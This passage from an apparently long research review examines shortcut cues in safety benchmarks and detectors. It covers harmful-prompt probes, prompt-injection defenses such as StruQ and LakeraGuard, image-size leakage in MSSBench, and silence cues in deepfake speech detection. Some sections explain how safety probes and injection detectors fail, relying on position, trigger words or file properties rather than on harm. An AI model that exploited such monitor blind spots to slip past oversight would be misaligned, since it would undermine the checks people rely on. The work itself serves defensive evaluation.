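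The pooled figure of 0.912 needs some care because it combines predictions from seventeen separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Fomin had to pool them because a single-label dataset has no pairs of harmful and harmless items, and so no AUROC of its own. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav, which suggests that part of the fall comes from differences in scale rather than worse ranking within each dataset. Ranking did get much worse on some datasets, however. Among the mixed datasets, which have their own AUROCs, held-out values ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA.

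### What the two tests can each miss

A null-input baseline removes the content of each request and lets the classifier learn from whatever still identifies the source dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead keeps the full text and tests the classifier on a dataset excluded from training, so nobody has to decide where the request ends and the template begins. The result is less specific, because a new dataset brings new harms as well as new formatting, and either could lower performance.

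Fomin shows how much the content can matter. When Fomin removed AdvBench and HarmBench from the training data one at a time, average accuracy on the two was 71.1%. When both were removed together, leaving no direct harmful requests from either in the training data, it fell to 44.6%. Some of that loss is probably legitimate, because the probe had fewer examples of harmful requests to learn from. A null-input baseline does not have this ambiguity, since its input contains no harmful content to learn.

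Holding out a source has the opposite weakness, because it misses shortcuts that several sources share. If every harmful dataset consisted of commands and every harmless one of questions, a probe that detected commands would pass the test each time. Fomin warns that the method understates the problem when datasets were built in similar ways. Running the null-input baseline itself with one source held out would distinguish shared artifacts from local ones, because the residue would still predict labels on the new source only if the artifact were shared.

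To look for the shortcuts directly, Fomin turned to sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given prompt, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a token. A logistic regression on these features gives each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ, and its retention is

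*r*ⱼ = the smallest value of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ over all datasets *i*

where *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight after retraining without dataset *i*. A feature with a retention near 1 matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it lost half or more of its weight when some dataset left, or changed sign.

By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. Eight of them barely distinguished harmful from harmless prompts and mainly indicated that a prompt came from a particular dataset. The other six did fire more often on harmful prompts, so comparing firing rates alone would not have identified them as shortcuts. One kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset. Mosscap, which has a fixed system prompt, accounted for more shortcuts than any other dataset. With other reasonable cut-offs, shortcuts made up between 14%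 and 56% of the top 50 features.

Fomin tested whether these features caused the fall in AUROC and does not attribute it to them. Deleting all 14 changed the average held-out AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information.

Fomin also tried a broader deletion, removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best distinguish the datasets. This did lower average held-out accuracy, by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Information about source and information about harm therefore overlap in the activations, which is unsurprising for a dataset like InjecAgent, where the source and the type of attack nearly coincide. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried, including reweighting the datasets and training against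 a dataset classifier, improved held-out accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

### Harmless prompts in the shape of harmful ones

Test prompts from a new source differ from the training prompts in many ways at once. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to change only whether the prompts were harmful. They trained probes on the last-layer activations of several language models, and each training set paired one harmful collection, such as AdvBench, with one harmless collection, such as the general instructions in Alpaca. A prompt's source therefore determined its label, and a classifier could score 100% by telling the two collections apart.

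On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words (*n*-grams), scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. This comparison shows that the benchmark is easy, but it doesn't show that the probes use the same cues as the classifier. The classifier is not a null-input baseline, because it counts the dangerous words too.

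The probes did much worse on unfamiliar collections. When trained on Alpaca and the harmful collection BeaverTailsEval, probes on seven language models caught between 10.5% and 30.5% of HarmBench. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful collection instead, they caught at most 7.5%. Fomin's probe, trained on sixteen datasets rather than two, caught 42.8%. Training on more varied sources may help, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

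To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to replace each dangerous term in the harmful prompts with a harmless one that looked or sounded similar, keeping the grammar and number of words the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then ran the probes on the rewritten prompts without retraining.

The correct answer for a rewritten prompt is "harmless", so low accuracy means false alarms. (One of the paper's table captions describes accuracy on these prompts as high, but the figures in the table are low, and the later experiments make sense only if "harmless" is correct.) Across three language models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original data to between 8.0% and 37.0% on the rewritten prompts. The drops ranged from 63.0 to 90.6 points. In the worst case, a probe on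 Gemma-3-4b flagged 92% of the harmless versions of JailbreakBench's prompts.

For two of the collections, Wang and colleagues went on to have GPT-4o paraphrase the rewritten prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing their sentence structure. These are the accuracies for probes whose harmless training data came from Alpaca:

| Language model | Harmful collection | Original | Rewritten as harmless | Rewritten, then paraphrased |
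|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The rewritten prompts are a matched control because they keep the residue of the originals but replace the harmful content with harmless content. "How to make a bread" is slightly odd English but a plausible prompt, so the probe's response to it is easier to interpret than its response to an empty string or a sentence with words removed. The substitution also avoids the need to divide a single sentence into content and residue.

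The result can be used to approximate a frozen ablation. The Gemma probe in the first row flagged 75.6% of the harmless versions of AdvBench, and its score on the original data suggests that it flagged almost none of the Alpaca prompts. On an equal mixture of the two, it would correctly identify the source collection for about 87% of prompts, although none of them are harmful. The probe could therefore have achieved most of its original success from wording and structure.

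The probes may not have ignored harm altogether, since their classification of between 8% and 37% of the prompts changed when the harmful content was removed. No harmless prompt in the training data had AdvBench's phrasing, so the probes could separate the two classes without learning to distinguish harmful topics from harmless ones. The rewriting also has weaknesses. A harmless term that resembles a dangerous one may have similar activations, and GPT-4o may have left some prompts that a careful reader would still find objectionable.

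The recovery on the paraphrases is harder to interpret. The probes also classified most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless, so the paraphrases, which are harmless, may have scored well only because they were unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues instead take the recovery as proof that the probes depend on instructional patterns. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would help decide between these explanations. If the probes classified those as harmless too, the recovery would have little to do with detecting harm.

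The probes responded to single words as well as to structure. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. The language models themselves did far better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was malicious, with accuracies of 96.5% to 100% on four of the original collections. This suggests that the models have an ability to recognise harm that the probes don't use, but those prompts have the same confounds. Asking the models about the rewritten prompts would give better evidence.

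### Position, trigger words and topic in defences against prompt injection

Guard models and fine-tuned chat models can learn similar shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods for training a chat model to resist prompt injection, and five detectors that screen prompts before they reach a model. All the test prompts were harmless, so every refusal or flag counted as an error.

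They first tested position, the purest form of residue because the same question can appear anywhere in a prompt. They put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and counted refusals of each. Without a defence, Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. After StruQ training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Injected instructions usually come late in a prompt, so a late position was a good predictor of an attack during training. However, StruQ deliberately trains models to favour a prompt's instruction field over its data field, so if a second question looks like part of the data, refusing it may be close to what the designers intended.

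The evidence on trigger words illustrates why a control should use the same prompts. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, a difference of nearly 50 points. The two sets have different origins, however, and may differ in more than those words. When Li and colleagues deleted the words from the 113 prompts, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%:

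| Detector | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Same prompts, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words themselves account for about 30 points for ProtectAI's detector, 11 for LakeraGuard and less than one for Deepset's, which flags most harmless prompts anyway. Deleting them is the reverse of a null-input test because it removes only the suspected cue from the prompt. The complementary test would be a frozen ablation that keeps an attack's wrapper and deletes the instruction inside it.

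Li and colleagues' third claim, that the defended models cope badly with unfamiliar topics, is less well supported. Accuracy on exam questions fell after defence training, but the experiment had no matched set of questions on familiar topics. Refusals, shorter answers or general damage from the training could also explain the drop.

### Where activations beat the text

A word count that does as well as a probe has the practical advantage of needing no access to the model's internals. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) is a framework for testing whether readings of a model's internals lead to good decisions. It calls a probe a "redundant signal" if it only repeats what the prompt or the model's output already shows.

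The probes in Sandoval and Topcu (2026), *Regime-Conditional Verification*, do not fit that description. They read the internal state of a finished safety classifier and estimate whether its verdict is wrong under a policy chosen by the operator. If an error seems likely, the system reverses the verdict. Sandoval and Topcu tested this with three classifiers on two datasets. The probes' "caught share", the fraction of unsafe items passed by the classifier that the correction then flags, was between 0.291 and 0.806.

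They then cited Wang and colleagues' criticism of probes and gave the same task to a text-only classifier. Its inputs were weighted counts of single words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters, with up to 50,000 word features and 50,000 character features. It used the same training items, targets and decision threshold as the probes. Its caught share ranged from 0.066 to 0.558, and it trailed the probe by at least 21.6 points in all six combinations of classifier and dataset.

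The text contained everything the safety classifier had received, so the probes' advantage must lie in how usable their information was. The comparison was slightly uneven because Sandoval and Topcu did not tune the text classifier's regularisation (the penalty on large weights) for each case, but that is unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than 20 points.

The finding limits how far Wang and colleagues' result can extend but does not contradict it. Sandoval and Topcu point out that their probes predict whether a verdict is correct, not whether an input is harmful, and that they did not repeat the original *n*-gram comparison. Their measure also concentrates on unsafe items that a trained classifier missed, whose wording is presumably less obviously harmful. Because the word counts covered whole prompts and responses, beating them shows that a probe uses more than vocabulary, but it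 does not show how well a classifier would do on those datasets with the content removed.

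## File properties and missing images in image benchmarks

Anyone can read an image file's width, height, size in bytes, format and compression level without looking at the picture. None of these properties should decide whether a scene is dangerous, so they are easier to classify as residue than stock phrases in a text prompt are.

### Requests that depend on the picture

In a situational-safety benchmark, the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on what the picture shows. Asking how to practise running is harmless if the picture shows a clean walkway, but if it shows the edge of a cliff, a good assistant would warn the user. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MSSBench, a benchmark of such cases. It has 1,200 chat cases, in which a user asks a question about a photograph, and 760 embodied cases, in which a household robot receives an instruction.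 Half of the cases in each set are safe and half are unsafe.

For the chat cases, Zhou and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a large public image collection, as safe scenes. GPT-4o suggested an activity for each photograph, such as swinging a bat on a baseball field, and then a place where it would be unsafe, such as inside a shop. Zhou and colleagues searched Bing for pictures of the unsafe places, and three researchers checked the results by hand. The safe and unsafe photographs therefore come from different sources, like the harmful and harmless prompts in many text benchmarks.

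*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tests how much of the label a classifier can recover without seeing the scene. Its file reader is a logistic regression trained on the width, height, aspect ratio, byte size, longest side, JPEG quality and format of each image file. Its request reader is an existing multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text) that receives the request and no image. In this report's terms, the file reader is a retrained baseline and the request reader is a frozen ablation.

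The request reader's AUROC on MSSBench chat is exactly 0.5 because every request appears equally often with a safe photograph and with an unsafe one.

### A rule about image size

The file reader had an AUROC of 0.879 on the chat cases. A simpler rule, which labels a case unsafe if the longest side of its image exceeds 640 pixels, is correct on 988 of the 1,200 cases (82.3%). The longest side exceeds 640 pixels in 430 of the 600 unsafe images and 42 of the 600 safe ones.

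Barrios and Barrios gave seven commercial models the same cases, with both image and request, and asked for a one-word verdict:

| Classifier | All cases | Safe cases | Unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 82.5% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 93.0% | 71.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 82.5% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 96.5% | 61.2% |
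| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 92.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 84.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 81.8% | 49.7% |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the rule. Muse Spark and DeepSeek scored close enough to the rule that chance could explain the difference, and the other four did worse. Unusable replies counted as errors, which lowered DeepSeek's accuracy the most. Excluding its 41 unusable replies, its accuracy would be about 82%.

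To check that the 640-pixel cut was not tuned to these cases, Barrios and Barrios randomly divided the chat cases into halves 200 times, keeping cases that shared an image or a request pairing in the same half. Each time, they chose the cut that was most accurate on one half and scored it on the other. The chosen cut was 640 pixels in 197 splits and 720 in the other three, and average accuracy on the other half was again 82.3%. The rule works because the web images are usually larger than the COCO photographs.

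### Whether the models use image size

A model that only matches the size rule's accuracy may still be judging the scenes. Barrios and Barrios tested this by letterboxing, which places each picture in a frame of fixed dimensions, here 1024 × 1024 pixels, and fills the unused space. Like deleting trigger words from a prompt, this removes the suspected cue and keeps the content. They then rescored four open models without retraining them:

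| Model | AUROC, original images | AUROC, letterboxed images |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 0.860 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 0.659 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.658 | 0.754 |

The two best models lost only 0.006 and 0.013 AUROC (the first figure comes from unrounded scores). They would have lost much more if they had relied mainly on size, so they do not depend on the benchmark's label leak. The weaker models improved, which Barrios and Barrios had not predicted. Letterboxing may not remove every trace of the original file, since the padding still reveals the picture's shape.

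The commercial models return only a verdict, so Barrios and Barrios checked five of them on the 212 cases that the size rule gets wrong. Because 80% of these cases are unsafe, a model that called more cases unsafe would look good on them, so they checked each class separately. A model that followed size would do badly on large safe images and small unsafe ones. None of the five showed a clear drop on either, and all five were 6.7 to 13.6 points more accurate on the small unsafe images than on the other unsafe images.

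This evidence covers prompted models. It may not apply to a guard model fine-tuned on part of MSSBench, because the size rule would give the right answer on four out of five training cases.

### The corrected split

Barrios and Barrios also released a smaller version of MSSBench chat, designed to remove the size cue. The full version has 600 contrasts, their term for a safe case and its paired unsafe case. They kept the 142 contrasts whose two images have longest sides within 20% of each other, then dropped those in which the file reader clearly identified the unsafe image, which left 88. On this corrected split, the size rule's accuracy is 50.0% and the file reader's AUROC is 0.427.

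The figure of 0.427 does not prove that file properties have stopped predicting the label, because any rule does worse on cases selected for its failures. For example, a classifier that scores images at random has an AUROC of about 0.5. If someone discards the contrasts that it happened to order correctly by a wide margin, its AUROC on the rest will fall below 0.5, although the images have not changed. The same is true of the "hard" SNLI items that Gururangan and colleagues selected.

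A fairer test trains a new classifier on the selected cases. Barrios and Barrios refitted the file reader within the corrected split, using cross-validation, and its AUROC rose to 0.597. To estimate how often luck would produce a result this far from chance, they randomly swapped the labels within contrasts 1,000 times, which gave a *p* value of 0.043. The 95% confidence interval, which they computed separately by resampling the cases, runs from 0.383 to 0.686 and includes 0.5. This is modest evidence of a weak remaining signal. On all 142 size-matched contrasts, the refitted reader had an AUROC of 0.675, with an interval that excludes 0.5. Readers based on simple pixel statistics found no reliable signal in the 88, but the two sources may still differ in photographic style.

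When the test set changed, none of the commercial models' accuracies moved by more than 6 points, while the rule's fell by 32. The split's small size limits its use for comparing good models, since differences of 4.5 points or less between the five API models could be due to chance.

### The Benchmark Card

To make such checks routine, Barrios and Barrios propose a Benchmark Card with seven measured fields. The first two are the scores of the file reader and the request reader. The file-leakage field records whether a file property, such as size or source, determines the label. The controlled-subset field identifies any released set of cases on which the known cues fail.

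The remaining fields describe the scores of fourteen open models with 0.5 to 9.7 billion parameters. Situation share is the proportion of the variation in a model's scores that comes from the situation (the request, the image or the pairing) after the label's effect is removed.

Another field compares ranking with labelling. One chat contrast has a user asking for camera settings to photograph moving trains, first from above a rail yard and then while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B put the probability of "unsafe" at 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second. It ranked the two correctly but called both safe, because neither probability reached 50%. Let *R* be the share of contrasts that a model ranks correctly, *A* its accuracy, and *A** its accuracy with the best single threshold. Then

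*R* − *A* = (*A** − *A*) + (AUROC − *A**) + (*R* − AUROC)

The first bracket is the error that a better threshold would remove. The second comes from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe cases, and the third from ordering that holds only within a contrast. For Qwen3.5-2B on the chat cases, *R* is 88.0% and *A* is 69.8%, and the threshold accounts for 9.3 points of the 18.2-point gap. Some gap is normal, because picking the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one scene alone. Ten of the fourteen models had a larger gap than expected from their AUROC.

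The last field, prevalence sensitivity, records how much of the threshold error a simple method removes when half of a batch of cases is unsafe and when a tenth is. The method sets the threshold at the batch's average score, so it needs no labels.

| Benchmark | Best size rule | File reader, AUROC | Request reader, AUROC (best / median) | Situation share | Models with *R* clearly above *A* | Threshold error removed (50% / 10% unsafe) | Controlled subset |
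|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 82.3% | 0.879 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.27 | 12 of 14 | 65.9% / 30.8% | 88 contrasts |
| MSSBench embodied | 51.3% | 0.484 | 0.718 / 0.645 | 0.55 | 10 of 14 | 77.8% / 45.4% | 150 contrasts with identical requests |
| VSCBench | 51.3% | not measured (accuracy 53.2%) | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.47 | 13 of 14 | 18.0% / −9.9% | None |
| ASIMOV | 52.8% | 0.477 | 0.758 / 0.650 | 0.42 | 9 of 14 | −8.4% / −16.6% | None |
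| MOSSBench with SIUO | 58.2% | 0.601 | 0.760 / 0.706 | 0.26 | No contrasts | 11.7% / −20.6% | MOSSBench alone, 544 cases |
| HoliSafe | 56.1% | 0.578 | 0.914 / 0.831 | 0.41 | 13 of 14 | 70.4% / 26.9% | 573 contrasts that share an image |

A negative figure in the threshold column means the method made the labels less accurate. The size rule should be compared with the majority share. Its 58.2% on MOSSBench with SIUO is barely above the 57.8% from calling everything unsafe.

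Of the image benchmarks, VSCBench has the labels that are hardest to predict without seeing the images. It pairs each request with three safe and three unsafe images, and neither a classifier given only file properties nor one given only the request did much better than chance. ASIMOV is designed so that file properties can't predict the label, because each of its 59 photographs appears with both labels. However, its requests differ, and their text contains a cue to the label.

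### Cues from the request and the item's origin

MOSSBench tests whether models refuse harmless requests because a picture looks alarming. It has a list of 300 benign items, all safe, and a list of 244 contrast items, all unsafe. Barrios and Barrios merged it with SIUO, a list of 167 unsafe cases from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024). Each SIUO case pairs an image and a text that are harmless separately but risky together. Knowing which of the three lists an item came from is enough to label it without error.

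That would be true of any benchmark sorted into a safe list and an unsafe one. It becomes a problem when the lists differ in ways a classifier can detect, as they do here. Within MOSSBench alone, the request reader's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 across the fourteen models. Merging MOSSBench with SIUO distorts scores in the other direction, because 13 of the 14 models rated SIUO's items safer than MOSSBench's unsafe ones. Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.819 on MOSSBench and 0.719 on the merged set, so its score depends on how many items each source contributes.

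HoliSafe labels the image, the request and their combination separately as safe or unsafe. Barrios and Barrios used 682 cases in which all three are safe and 718 in which only the combination is unsafe. Neither the image nor the request alone should be enough to predict the combination's label, but Molmo2-O-7B reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the request alone and 0.874 with the image as well. Six other models also ranked the cases better without the image. Most of the images appear with both labels, so any difference between two cases with the same image must come from the request. Barrios and Barrios conclude that HoliSafe scores should not count as evidence of visual reasoning about situations.

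Sharing images across labels does protect HoliSafe from the file reader. The file reader's AUROC was low overall, at 0.578, but it was 0.503 on images that appear with both labels and 0.866 on the 263 cases whose image has only one label.

The request cue matters for classifiers trained on HoliSafe. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) trains detectors on 1,000 cases from each of HoliSafe's five categories. A detector trained this way could learn which requests tend to go with unsafe combinations, and a request-only baseline would measure how well it could perform from the requests alone. *VLSBench* (2024) describes a related problem, visual leakage, in which the text repeats the safety information in the image. To address this, it pairs safe texts with both safe and unsafe images.

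The embodied half of MSSBench shows how much the wording of instructions can contribute to scores. In 230 of its 380 contrasts, the safe and unsafe scenes come with different instructions. On these, the best model had an AUROC of 0.822 with the image, and the best request reader had 0.872. On the 150 contrasts with identical instructions, no model exceeded 0.598. The two groups contain different scenes and may differ in difficulty, but all fourteen models scored near chance when the instructions were identical, so it is hard to credit the higher scores in the first group to vision.

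### Training a text-only model on the test set

The request readers were not trained on the benchmarks' labels, and a model that was might do better. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how well such a model does before a benchmark is released. The training is meant to test the benchmark, not to prepare models for it.

Many multimodal benchmarks consist of a test set only. Brown and colleagues therefore divide its questions into five parts, fine-tune a language model on the text and answers of four, and test it on the fifth without images. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. They compare these scores with those of the same model, Qwen2-7B, before fine-tuning:

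| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which gained the most, build their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that include one.

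MMMU, a set of academic questions, is the opposite case. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without images, but training on the other questions did not help Qwen2-7B. Models that succeed without the images seem to use knowledge they already have. A low score before training can also be misleading. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

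A model can learn these patterns without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new training questions from VSI-Bench's templates and fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. The model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with video input and by 18.8 points without it.

Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, using filters aimed at predictable answers. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap therefore widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The random comparison is useful because pruning has the same selection problem as the corrected split. They did not retrain their diagnostic on the remaining questions, but they recommend doing so before releasing a pruned benchmark.

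None of these five benchmarks concerns safety, but the procedure would work on HoliSafe or MOSSBench with SAFE and UNSAFE as the answers. A small gain would not rule out a problem with the benchmark, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

### Compression and size in AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images often train on datasets in which file properties reveal which images are generated. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset of real photographs and images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and the generated images are PNG files, which discard none, so a rule that checked only the file format would classify every image correctly. A detector normally receives pixels rather than the file's name, but JPEG compression leaves traces in the pixels.

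Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images, and detectors trained on GenImage then misclassified many of them as photographs. The detectors may have learned to recognise compression, or compression may have destroyed the traces left by the generator.

Testing real photographs that had never been compressed separates the two explanations, because these photographs contain no generator traces for compression to destroy. A detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.45% of them as real. This rose to 94.84% after light compression, at a JPEG quality of 95, and to 100% at a quality of 60, so compression itself was making the detector more likely to classify images as real.

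Image dimensions were a second cue. Each generator in GenImage produces square images of one size, such as 128 × 128 pixels for BigGAN and 1024 × 1024 for Midjourney, while the photographs vary in size. Even after compression was equalised in the training data, several detectors made more errors on photographs whose dimensions were similar to those of the generated images used in training.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on photographs and generated images with matching compression and similar dimensions. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for one network and from 74.09% to 85.83% for another, even though the training set was less than a quarter of its original size. But accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. The size cue had raised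 the earlier result for that pairing.

A detector that never trains on GenImage has less opportunity to learn its file formats. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited detection scores computed from existing models, such as how well an image is preserved after encoding and decoding. When they saved every image as a JPEG of the same quality, AUROC changed by at most 0.01. This resembles the letterboxing result, where removing a cue barely affected models that had not been trained on it.

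The file formats still distorted a different measurement. Before this correction, one score's AUROC for detecting generated images appeared to improve under heavy compression, from 0.740 to 0.762. The photographs had already been JPEG-compressed, so further compression initially affected them less than the generated images. After the correction, the rise was half as large, and almost all of it came from BigGAN's images.

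Images with the same format and dimensions may still have file properties that reveal which class they belong to. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, evaluated a combination of detectors on 2,000 faces, all of them 1024 × 1024 JPEG files. They later found that the JPEG header, which records compression settings, was enough to separate real faces from generated ones. They acknowledge that this limits every result they report on that collection. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) takes a stricter precaution, saving all images through the same process so that even the tables of numbers that control JPEG compression match byte for byte.

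## Silence in speech and deepfake benchmarks

A speech recording contains silence before the speaker begins, between phrases, and after the last word. Keeping only this silence removes both the words and the voice. Detectors of fake speech are supposed to judge the voice, so the remaining silence is a natural input for testing them.

Recorded silence has a length and usually contains faint noise from the room and the microphone. In a synthetic recording, it also contains whatever the software generated where there was no speech. An experimenter can therefore keep the sound of the silence or only its length, and the two choices can give very different results.

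### One number per recording

ASVspoof is a series of challenges for detectors that protect voice-login systems from faked speech. The 2019 edition took its genuine speech from VCTK, a collection recorded in a hemi-anechoic chamber (a room that absorbs most echoes), according to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019). The fakes discussed here come from 19 systems, numbered A01 to A19. Most are text-to-speech systems, which generate speech from text. The others do voice conversion, which alters a recording of one person to sound like another.

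Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is a detector's error rate at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings:

EER = share of fakes accepted = share of genuine recordings rejected

A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random scores give 50%. At the threshold where the EER is measured, both classes have the same error rate, so accuracy is 100% minus the EER, whatever the mix of genuine and fake items.

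*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 had much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fakes. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training data, so the generated speech starts almost immediately.

To measure how well leading silence alone distinguishes real from fake speech, they trained a small neural network on a single number per recording, the seconds of silence before the speech starts. This retrained baseline had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.12% on the evaluation set (about 85% accuracy) and 31.09% on the development set.

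The development fakes come from the same six systems as the training fakes, while 11 of the 13 systems in the evaluation set are new. The shortcut worked well on these unfamiliar systems because more of them left out the silence.

Müller and colleagues also trained four stronger detectors with and without the silence at the ends of the recordings. Three are common network designs, and the fourth, RawNet2, was an official baseline for the 2021 challenge.

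| Detector | EER with silence | EER with silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.87% | 27.23% |
| CNN-GRU | 7.48% | 26.27% |
| LSTM | 8.33% | 27.28% |
| RawNet2 | 3.61% | 15.50% |

With the silence trimmed, the first three detectors did worse on the full speech than the small network had done using only the length of the silence. Giving the detectors that length as an extra input did not help, presumably because they could already extract it from the recording.

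When Müller and colleagues trimmed silence from only the evaluation set, the EER of an LSTM trained on complete recordings rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. Some of that increase probably comes from the mismatch between training and test data, since an LSTM trained on trimmed recordings had an EER of 27.28%. That is well below the 50% expected by chance, so the speech itself carries some information about the label.

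Müller and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on this dataset may decide mainly by how long the silence lasts. Their single-number baseline shows that duration alone would be enough for a fairly good score. The trimming experiments don't isolate duration, because trimming also removes any sound within the silence.

### The length of silence and its sound

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, separated the two. They first ran a voice activity detector, a program that labels each short frame of audio as speech or silence, and computed the share of silence in each recording:

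*P* = *N*ₛ / *N*ₜ

where *N*ₛ is the number of silent frames and *N*ₜ the total number. Genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 average about 0.4. Most text-to-speech fakes have a much smaller share, but converted voices have about the same share as genuine ones because they inherit the pauses of the original recording.

They then trained detectors on three altered versions of the recordings. The first blanked out the speech and kept the silence. The second replaced the silence with zeros, which preserves its length and position but deletes its sound. The third cut the silence out. The table gives EERs for one detector, SENet, on all the evaluation fakes and on two of the systems. The first row uses *P* itself as the score, with no network.

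| What remains | A10 (text-to-speech) | A18 (voice conversion) | All 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of silence only | 0.39% | 46.3% | 18.2% |
| Silence, with speech blanked out | 0.65% | 6.22% | 6.24% |
| Speech, with silence set to zero | 0.81% | 5.15% | 3.44% |
| Speech, with silence cut out | 35.0% | 2.38% | 20.1% |
| Complete recording | 0.37% | 1.24% | 1.14% |

SENet detects A10 almost entirely by the length of the silence. The share of silence alone identifies A10's fakes almost perfectly, and setting the silence to zero does little harm because it preserves the length. Removing the silence raises the EER to 35.0%. A10 uses Tacotron2, which generates high-quality speech but no silence at the beginning or end, so SENet detects it poorly without that cue.

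A18 is the opposite case. The proportion of silence in a recording is nearly useless for detecting A18's output, with an EER of 46.3%, but a detector given only the silence gets 6.22%. The sound of the silence must therefore differ between A18's output and genuine recordings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the waveform generator cannot reproduce the breaths, lip contact and random noise of a real pause.

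A detector's design also affects what it can extract from silence. With the speech blanked out, a second network, LCNN, had an overall EER of 18.5%, slightly worse than using the share of silence alone, while a third, AASIST, had 11.2%. An experimenter who tested only LCNN might have concluded that the sound of the silence contained nothing useful.

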